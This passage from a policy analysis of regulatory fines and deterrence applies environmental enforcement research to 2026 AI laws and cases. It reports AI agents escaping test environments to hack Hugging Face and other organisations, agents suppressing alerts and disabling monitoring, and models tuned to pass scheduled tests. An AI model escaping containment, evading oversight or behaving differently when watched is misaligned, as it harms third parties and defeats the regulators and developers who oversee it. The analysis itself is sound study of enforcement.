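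This large estimate rests on only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 authorities. A simple comparison of years after a fine with other years gives a similar drop, 62%, so the result doesn't depend on the statistical corrections. But regulators may impose fines during a wider crackdown or after an unusually bad year, and violations would then fall partly for other reasons. Fines were also rare, with about one for every 18 violations. Where fines are common, companies would learn less about the regulator from another one.

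Other research supports the direction of the result. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* and concluded that enforcement deters violations at the sanctioned plant and at others, and also reduces emissions at plants that already comply. Gray and Shadbegian had described earlier studies more cautiously, saying they generally found that enforcement has "some effect".

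### Raising the penalty alone

Companies learn from an additional fine that the regulator is willing to act, so the fine's effect can't be attributed to the size of the penalty. Stafford (2002), in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*, studied a case closer to Becker's question, a large increase in the penalties that American law allowed for hazardous waste violations. Shimshack and Ward report that violations fell after the change, but that the study had no data on the penalties regulators actually imposed.

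The fall in violations fits Becker's theory, but Tsebelis accepted that a short-run fall was possible too. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, such as more inspections or new guidance in the same years. A higher maximum fine matters only if companies expect the regulator to use it. If the fine cap in the running example rose to 4,000 and the regulator kept imposing 400, a well-informed developer would have no reason to change its behaviour.

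Shimshack and Ward's study of the mills provides a little evidence on how the size of fines affects violations. They estimate that a 1% increase in fines reduced violations by 0.11%, so doubling every fine would reduce them by about 7%. This seems to favour more frequent fines over larger ones. However, there were so few fines that the estimate mostly reflects the difference between years with a fine and years without one.

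*Certainty of Punishment* notes that several studies of regulated firms had estimated the effects of the probability and severity of punishment, but none had formally compared them. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2012) explain that such a comparison requires measuring what companies believe about their chance of punishment, as well as what regulators do. They gave environmental managers hypothetical scenarios and asked how they would respond. This measures beliefs directly, though managers may not do what they say they would.

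Neither lever does much about violations that a company doesn't know it is committing. Stafford, in *Rational or Confused Polluters*, found that both calculation and ignorance of complicated rules are needed to explain hazardous waste violations. If 8 of 20 violators misunderstand the rule, a fine that deters the other 12 still leaves 8 violations. Clear guidance would do more to prevent these violations, which may be common at first under a new AI law.

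### Escalating fines under the Clean Air Act

According to Shimshack and Ward (2019), many American agencies, including those responsible for medicines, workplace safety and financial markets, routinely treat frequent violators more harshly. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this practice helps control air pollution.

Their data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013, with about 2.4 million quarterly observations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts classify each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a high-priority violator. A high-priority violator can leave that status only after resolving all its violations.

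| | Compliant | Regular violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of observations** | 95.6% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| **Chance of inspection per quarter** | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| **Average fine per quarter** | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

In one example from 2011, workers at a Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak made the refinery a high-priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, the regulator doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery then invested twice in pollution control and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

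In the model, the regulator decides each quarter whether to inspect, and then sets the fine and the plant's status according to what it and the plant learn about the plant's performance. A plant that is out of compliance then chooses whether to invest in pollution control. Its cost for the quarter is

cost of fines + cost of inspections + cost of violations + cost of high-priority status + cost of any investment.

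The plant invests if it expects to save more in later costs than it spends. Investing doesn't always bring it into compliance. Of the high-priority violators that invested in one quarter, 49% were compliant in the next, 26% were regular violators and 25% were still high-priority violators. All the high-priority violators that didn't invest kept that status.

Blundell and colleagues estimated how the regulator behaves in each situation, without trying to work out its goals, and assumed that plants know this behavior. They could then infer the plants' costs from their choices. For example, if plants invest when this saves them $500,000 in expected fines, but not when it saves $400,000, an investment must be about as costly to them as a fine of between $400,000 and $500,000. Such comparisons are possible because penalties escalate at different rates across regions and industries, so the savings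 from investing vary.

When the model treats all plants as having the same costs, an investment is as costly to a plant as a fine of about $480,000, and a quarter in high-priority status is as costly as a fine of $10,900. These amounts are in dollars of fines, which can cost a plant more than their face value because a fine can also bring legal bills and bad publicity. A survey put average spending on air pollution equipment at $1.1 million for plants that bought any, or 2.3 times the $480,000. Blundell and colleagues suggest that each dollar of fines may cost a plant close to $3, since the survey understates the full cost of compliance.

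They then simulated other policies, using a version of the model in which plants have different costs. To remove escalation, they charged regular and high-priority violators the same fine and assumed that high-priority status had no cost of its own. In the published paper, this raises pollution damage by 164% if total fines stay the same. If the regulator raises fines until pollution is back at its original level, total fines increase by 519%. The table gives detailed results from a 2019 version of the paper, which differ slightly from the published ones.

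| Policy | Plants in high-priority status | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| No escalation, same total fines | 30.1% | $300 | $3.97 million |
| No escalation, same pollution | 2.7% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
| Fines for high-priority violators doubled | 1.0% | $350 | $1.47 million |

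Escalating fines can lead developers to make the same repairs as a high constant fine would, while charging them less. For example, two developers each have a safety fault, which one can repair for 100 and the other for 300. The regulator fines them in every period until they repair it. Their discount factor is 0.95, so avoiding a fine in every later period is worth 19 times the fine today. Avoiding a constant fine of 5 is worth only 95, so neither developer makes the repair. Avoiding a constant fine of 20 is worth 380, so both pay 20 once and then make the repair. If the fine starts at 5 and rises to 20 in the next period, both still make the repair but pay only 5, because the threat of the larger fine is enough.

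The size of the simulated effect is much less certain than its direction. With total fines held constant, removing escalation raises pollution damage by only 21% if all plants have the same costs. The much larger figure comes from plants with high investment costs, which stop investing and accumulate in high-priority status. Even in that version, the 30.1% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The simulations also hold inspection policy fixed, so they can't show whether the regulator would change how it inspects in response to more violations.

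Like Harrington's scheme, escalation treats early violations leniently. When Blundell and colleagues simulated fines equal to the full pollution damage, the share of regular violators fell from 3.4% to 1.6% and pollution damage fell by 13%, but average fines were 182 times higher. A regulator whose fines are capped couldn't copy that policy.

### Publicity and lost business

The estimated cost of high-priority status may partly reflect damage to a plant's reputation. The EPA kept a watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations. Journalists obtained and published the list, which appears to have brought plants unwelcome attention from local politicians and environmental groups.

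Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured how publicising one company's safety violations affected other companies. In 2009, the American workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about violators whose penalties exceeded a cut-off. Cases just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike except for the publicity, so comparing them isolates its effect better than comparing all publicised and unpublicised cases. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

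This is another example of general deterrence, and it doesn't require a larger fine. A press release could make other companies revise their estimate of the detection probability or fear for their own reputations. The effect would probably be smaller for the best-known AI developers, whose violations would make the news anyway, and could be larger for smaller companies that adapt those developers' models and attract little attention.

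A company's reputational penalty is what it loses beyond fines, damages and the cost of putting things right, for example because customers leave or lenders ask for better terms. Researchers estimate it by measuring how much the company's stock market value falls when a violation becomes public, then subtracting those costs. If the value falls by 150 and the costs are 140, the reputational penalty is 10.

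*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation. For financial fraud, *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that the reputational penalty was more than seven times the legal one. The results probably differ because fraud harms investors, who can refuse to deal with the company again, while pollution mostly harms people who were never its customers.

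By this reasoning, an AI developer that leaks its customers' data could lose far more than the fine. A developer that skips a test for whether its model helps people make weapons mainly endangers outsiders, so its customers may not leave. In the running example, a loss of 100 beyond the fine reduced the required detection probability from 25% to 20%, but a regulator shouldn't count on that reduction when the danger is to outsiders.

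### Pollution on days without monitoring

Even reliable measurements may not reflect companies' usual conduct, because companies may behave differently while they are being measured. Many American air monitors operate only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, and the evidence suggested that polluters briefly cut emissions while the monitors were running. The gap was widest when an area was at risk of exceeding the legal limit. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* presents evidence that monitors were shut down strategically.

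Burnat and Davidson programmed their simulated company to behave this way, overstating its scores only between audits. A developer could do something similar by tightening a model's safeguards for a scheduled test and loosening them afterwards. To monitor as the satellite does, the regulator could test the model at unannounced times through the same service that customers use.

Random inspections are another answer, but the law may restrict them. Shimshack and Ward report that American water regulators couldn't choose mills purely at random, because a Supreme Court ruling required neutral criteria such as location and the time since the last inspection. These criteria make visits easier to predict. If lawmakers want an AI regulator to choose inspections with von Stengel's roulette wheel, they should therefore authorise random selection explicitly.

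### From factories to frontier developers

General deterrence, the effect of a fine on other firms, may carry over well to AI. Frontier developers have few rivals and can easily follow what happens to them. They also know little about how strict a new regulator will be, so an early fine could make them expect considerably stricter enforcement, and ignoring an early violation could make them expect considerably weaker enforcement. The effect may be limited to one jurisdiction, though. The study of paper mills assumed that mills respond only to enforcement in their own jurisdiction, and a developer would learn little from a European fine about how an American state enforces its law.

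In Gray and Shadbegian's study of 116 mills, plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If large AI companies behave similarly, inspections that never lead to a sanction will have little effect on them.

The small number of developers also makes the effects of fines much harder to measure. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of violating the standard in any year. Together they would average five violations over five years. If a fine cuts the rate by two-thirds, as in the paper industry, the average falls to about 1.7. But even if the fine had no effect, there would be about a 10% chance of two or fewer violations. Real cases would be even harder to interpret, because developers and their models change so much within five years.

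A paper mill's discharge has a numerical limit and is tested the same way every month, but whether a developer has tested a model adequately is partly a matter of judgment, and the best test may change with each model. The number of violations is also a poor measure of safety when harms are rare and large. A drop from five violations to one would look like a great success even if the five were late reports and the one was a missing test for a catastrophic risk.

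The most serious difference may be that a frontier developer's gain from releasing a model early can grow quickly with its market. The plants in the Clean Air Act study weighed fines against investments that cost them the equivalent of a few hundred thousand dollars in fines, and that amount was fairly stable. If a developer's gain from defecting is 100 this year and doubles annually, while the fine cap stays at 400, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 25% to 50% next year and 100% the year after. In the following year the gain is 800, and even certain detection would not deter it. A cap that rises with turnover avoids this only if turnover grows as fast as the gain from defecting, which is doubtful for a company that spends heavily now to win a market later.

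## The fines AI developers face and how they have been enforced

The European Union caps fines on AI developers at a share of their turnover, while California and New York set fixed sums for each violation. Regulators gained most of these powers only in 2026. By December of that year, the European Commission had questioned developers of general-purpose models but not fined any, and California had sued OpenAI under laws much older than its AI statute.

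### The largest fines the laws allow

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | What can lead to a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 101** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Breaking a model provider's duties, intentionally or negligently; withholding or misstating information; refusing access for an evaluation; ignoring required measures |
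| **California, SB 53** | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, in court | Not publishing required documents; false statements; not reporting incidents; departing from the developer's own safety framework |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027)** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general, in court | Not filing required reports; false statements |

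The AI Act also has a higher maximum fine of 7% of turnover for prohibited uses of AI. For model providers, the maximum is €15 million if turnover is below €500 million, and 3% of turnover if it is above that.

A company with a turnover of €50 billion, for example, faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion under Article 101. If the probability of detection is 25%, the expected fine is €375 million, so the company complies if defecting would save it €300 million but not if it would save €500 million. If the probability is only 5%, the company complies only when defecting would save it less than €75 million.

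California's fine doesn't increase with a company's revenue. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these companies and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Even if detection is certain, the fine can't deter a violation that saves more than $1 million. If the chance of detection is 25%, it only deters violations that save up to $250,000.

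A fine of $1 million per violation may be enough to enforce the cheaper duties. If filing a report costs $50,000, that fine deters a developer from skipping it as long as the chance of detection is at least 5%. But suppose that running the tests promised in its safety framework would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $10 million in sales. If the chance of detection were 25%, the state would need to be able to charge the developer with 40 separate violations to deter it from skipping the tests. A series of missing reports might count as that many violations, but a single decision to skip a test probably wouldn't.

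### Orders, market restrictions and surrendered profits

Besides fining developers, the AI Office can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to the legal news service Mondaq. If the company with a turnover of €50 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, it would lose about €1.7 billion in sales during two months off the market. That is more than the maximum fine, although the company would save some computing costs. A restriction also hurts businesses that have built products on the model. The regulator may therefore hesitate to impose one, and a developer with many such customers may count on that.

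Courts can also order disgorgement, which means giving up the profit from a violation. Disgorgement alone can't deter a developer unless detection is certain, because the developer keeps the profit whenever it isn't caught. In the running example, adding disgorgement reduces the fine needed at 25% detection from 400 to 300. An order to comply prevents further savings from the violation but lets the developer keep what it has already saved.

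Daily penalties put pressure on a developer that continues a violation after the regulator has found it. In *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, Rijo (2026) reports that amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 gave the AI Office the power to impose daily penalties of 5% over some AI systems. If that means 5% of average daily turnover, as it does under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company in the example could owe about €6.8 million per day, or €1.5 billion after about seven months.

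### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the enforcement activity in 2026 followed a single event. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet, but the agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In its later complaint, California alleged that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

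On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, faulting the company for failing to confirm that the testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The authorities learned of this failure without an inspection because it had a victim and the company announced it. Without the breakout, they might never have learned of the weakness in the testing environment. Darapaneni and colleagues' compliance game had the same weakness.

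### Information requests from Brussels

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is probably right, since he is a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU and describes the requests in detail.

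Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A regulator can see that a summary is missing without inspecting anyone, so it can wait for the developer to move first and still respond in time. It is much harder to see from outside whether a company has assessed its risks properly, and the first group of requests was a way to find out.

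Under the AI Act, a model provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks a safety duty, according to Mondaq. Suppose honest answers would certainly lead to a fine of 400, while silence would reduce the chance of that fine to 25%. If the penalty for silence were 50, a developer that stayed silent would expect to pay 150 in total, less than the 400 for answering. If the penalty were also 400, it would expect to pay 500 and would do better to answer. The penalty discourages withholding information only if the AI Office can recognise an incomplete answer and is willing to fine a company for it.

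The AI Office also has sources of information other than the developers. Mätzler reports that the office launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These companies may notice missing documents or unexpected behaviour long before an official does, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office acted on the advice of its scientific panel, which Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had convened on 9 October. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission asked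 how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

In December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg noted that proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that are still in testing.

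### Time limits and delay

On 12 October 2026, the Commission published draft rules for some of its AI cases, with adoption planned by the end of the year. Rijo explains that the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The draft also covers companies' access to the evidence against them and the protection of business secrets.

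The draft rules would apply to AI systems built into the largest online platforms and to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. They don't cover a developer's separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, so they wouldn't set the deadline for a fine under Article 101.

Restarting the limitation period gives the regulator more time to finish slow cases, but not to discover hidden violations. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance each year of discovering a hidden violation. The chance of discovering it within five years is about 41%. A limit of ten years from the date of the violation would raise this to about 65%, but the draft makes the extra years available only once an investigation has begun. They would mainly stop a developer from escaping a fine by dragging out an open case.

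Even when the regulator meets the deadline, delay weakens a fine of fixed size. If the developer in the running example discounts the future by 5% per year, a fine of 400 payable in two and a half years is worth about 352 today, so the detection probability has to rise from 25% to 28%. If it discounts by 20% per year because it is racing to win a market, the fine is worth about 229 and the probability has to rise to 44%.

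A cap based on turnover can offset this. Article 101 refers to turnover in the preceding financial year. If that means the year before the Commission's decision, as in European competition law, delay raises the cap for a growing company. If turnover doubles every year, waiting two years quadruples the largest possible fine. This affects deterrence only if the Commission uses the higher limit.

### California's lawsuit

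California moved faster than the EU. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in September 2026. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), though other accounts date the subpoena to September. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company announced the hack. This was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

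In its complaint, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order safer practices, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that these would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

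According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

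OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The attorney general disputes that cooperation in the complaint, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

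The state asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add others. Suing both the foundation and the company makes it harder to avoid payment by moving assets between them. What the penalty would amount to depends mostly on how the court counts violations:

- **One violation for each loss of control.** With 80 incidents and two defendants, the total is $400,000.
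- **One violation for each customer misled.** With a million customers and two defendants, the maximum is $5 billion.

The first total would be small for a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, while the second would exceed the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. A developer can't estimate its expected fine without guessing which count a court would accept, and the state's requests for disgorgement and court orders add to the uncertainty. An order to change its testing may matter more to OpenAI than the penalty, because it would affect how quickly the company can develop its next models.

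### Why not SB 53?

Neither of the two claims is for penalties under SB 53. The main published accounts of the complaint describe allegations of misleading statements and unauthorised access, and don't mention SB 53. That law could still play some part in the case, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

One likely reason is that SB 53 fits the incident poorly. Developers must report what the law calls critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. A loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury, and the reports of the Hugging Face attack describe neither. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls can also count. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Whether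 such behaviour meets the legal definition would depend on the details.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas the older laws let the state ask for the profits from OpenAI's conduct and for changes to its testing. An attorney general who wants to change how a company tests its models would therefore have reason to use the older laws even if SB 53 also applied.

Nine months earlier, a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group objected to the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models that pose a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put this model in that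 category, but the group said the company had released it without the safeguards.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure a model's ability to work independently. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

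The dispute shows a weakness in fining companies for breaking their own promises. A developer can reduce its expected fine by complying, but also by promising less or writing vaguely. If clear wording gave the state an 80% chance of proving a violation and ambiguous wording gave it 20%, ambiguity would cut the expected fine by $600,000 at the $1 million maximum, without any extra safety work. The law requires developers to publish their frameworks, so critics can point out vague wording, as they did here. But the state would still have to convince a court that a promise meant what the critics say.

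### Fines under older digital laws

European data protection law, the GDPR, has allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover since 2018. The largest fines have been well below that limit. In 2021, Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million, about 0.2% of its turnover in the previous year, but a court later annulled the fine. In 2023, Ireland's authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of its turnover, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

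The table shows what fines of these relative sizes would deter at an AI developer with a turnover of €50 billion.

| Fine as a share of turnover | Fine | Saving deterred at 25% detection | Saving deterred at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI Act maximum) | €1.5 billion | €375 million | €75 million |
| 1% (similar to Meta) | €500 million | €125 million | €25 million |
| 0.2% (similar to Amazon) | €100 million | €25 million | €5 million |

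If the Commission followed the GDPR pattern, a developer that assumed the maximum fine would therefore overestimate its expected fine. Annulments lower the expected fine further. If courts annulled half of all large fines, a regulator that caught and fined 25% of violators would have an effective detection probability of 12.5%.

The Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to identify and limit risks to their users, is a closer guide to the AI Act because the Commission enforces it directly. The German news site inSüdthüringen counts more than a dozen proceedings since April 2023 and 20 preliminary findings of a violation, but fines against only three companies: €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed the fine two years later. If proceedings against an AI developer began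 in January 2027 and took as long, a fine would come at the start of 2029, about two and a half years after the Hugging Face attack.

Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it aims to improve services rather than punish for its own sake. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised changes such as making it easier to report illegal content. Such settlements can improve a service years before a court case would, but they weaken deterrence if companies come to expect them. A developer that saves 100 per year by defecting and settles after two years by promising to comply keeps the 200 it saved. Adding a fine to the settlement would avoid this but give the company less reason to settle.

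### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Researchers have tried to measure how many companies comply with one local AI law, which can't be determined by counting fines. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that requires employers to publish an annual bias audit of any algorithm that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion, and to notify candidates of its use. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

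The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such algorithms, and each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a company without an audit is violating the law or exempt from it. A frontier developer has similar discretion when it decides for itself whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

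A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. The city had reviewed the same companies and found one. If all 17 cases were real, the city had detected about 6% of them. The city relied largely on complaints and received only two in two years, probably because few applicants know that an algorithm has assessed them.

Low detection rates and uncertainty about who was covered seem to have weakened the law more than the size of the fines did. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could cost an employer more than $500,000. A 6% chance of paying that comes to about $32,000, which may be more than an audit costs. An employer that expected the city to charge for every day would therefore have had a good reason to comply.

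### Reading a record with few fines

The absence of a European fine in the first four months is almost no evidence about whether the Commission is willing to impose one, because if a case takes two years, even a strict regulator would not have issued a fine yet. A longer absence would be more informative. Suppose a strict regulator would fine a violator within three years 80% of the time and a lax one 20% of the time. After three years without a fine, a developer that initially considered the two equally likely should lower its estimate of the chance that the regulator is strict from 50% to 20%.

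California sued within four months of learning about a serious incident, which is much stronger evidence of its willingness to act than of its willingness to use SB 53. An attorney general who prefers older laws for serious incidents may still use SB 53 for missing documents and false statements, where its fine is large compared with the cost of complying.

Most of what is known about detection comes from incidents that reached someone else's computers or that developers disclosed. Reuters reports that developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. During an investigation, the attorney general's office received OpenAI's report of more than 80 losses of control, which suggests that legal pressure can reveal incidents that public scrutiny misses. But the figure is the company's own count, so it can't be used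 to calculate what share of all incidents became known.

The lawsuit may also affect what other developers disclose. Anthropic and Meta have also reported incidents, and they can now see a rival facing penalties based partly on what it reported. California could apply Kaplow and Shavell's argument for reduced fines by seeking lower penalties for incidents that a company discloses promptly and higher ones for those it conceals, which would strengthen the incentive to report. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out would also be weaker if the state investigated similar incidents at its rivals.

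More than 30 companies had not published summaries of their training data, and they will test the Commission's willingness to fine sooner than the cases about rogue agents will. The violation is visible, the duty is fairly easy to meet, and no one has to prove what happened inside a testing environment. If some of these companies still publish nothing after a year, poor detection won't explain why the Commission has fined none of them, if that is the case.

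## When the obligations change during the game

A developer often has to decide on safety work before it knows which rules will apply when the work is finished. Lawmakers may postpone a duty, tighten it, or change which companies and models it covers. The developer's gain from defecting can also grow while the law stays the same. Each of these changes affects the basic condition differently.

| Change | Effect on the developer's calculation | Example from 2026 |
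|---|---|---|
| **Delay or repeal** | The developer may never have to pay the fine | The EU postponed duties for high-risk AI; Congress may override state laws |
| **Stricter standard** | Good results today may raise costs tomorrow | Codes of practice that follow the industry's best methods |
| **Altered scope** | The developer doesn't know whether the duty applies to it | The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still in testing |
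| **Rising gains** | A fixed fine offsets less and less of the saving | Proposals to fine developers by the day |

### Postponed duties

Suppose that a developer must spend 100 now to be ready for a duty that starts next year. If the duty starts on time and the developer isn't ready, its expected fine is 150. If lawmakers postpone the duty, it pays nothing. With *q* for the chance of postponement, the developer invests only if

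100 ≤ (1 − *q*) × 150,

which means that *q* can be at most one third. If the developer thinks a postponement is as likely as not, waiting costs it only 75 on average. The expected fine would have to rise to 200 to make it invest, and a fine cap may not allow that.

This calculation treats a postponement as a repeal. If the duty still takes effect a year later, a developer that waited has to spend the 100 then. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is equivalent to spending 90 today, so the developer invests now unless the chance of postponement exceeds 83%. A short delay therefore weakens deterrence much less than a repeal, as long as early preparation keeps its value. A record-keeping system would probably keep its value, but tests of a model that the developer will replace within a year would not.

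Under the AI Act, duties on high-risk AI were originally due to start in August 2026 for areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that European companies' worries about slower product development contributed to the delays.

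A company that spent 100 to be ready by August 2026 spent it 16 months too early. At the same discount factor, it lost about 13 compared with a rival that had done nothing. The loss is modest, but companies may remember it when the next deadline approaches. Expectations of delay can also be self-fulfilling. If most companies expect a postponement and don't prepare, lawmakers will face widespread violations on the start date, which gives them a reason to postpone.

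The Omnibus gave frontier developers no extra time to meet their duties as general-purpose model providers. The Commission could still enforce those duties from August 2026. However, developers did learn from the Omnibus that the EU will move a deadline under pressure.

### Federal override of state laws

In the United States, developers have to guess whether state AI laws will last, because Congress can override state law (preemption). A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force.

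The dispute has changed direction several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House again called for overriding state AI laws, and a group of senators led by Brian Schatz responded with a bill to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026).

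An executive order can make developers doubt that a state law will last, even though it can't repeal the law. If complying costs 100 and the expected fine for not complying is 150, a developer that sees a 20% chance of a court striking the law down treats the fine as 120 and still complies. At 40%, it treats the fine as 90 and doesn't comply.

The main proposals in the House have come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years but left state laws on the use of AI in place, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations"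 on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that turns Section 9(b) into a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses, which makes a ceiling less likely, although Trump could still veto a floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

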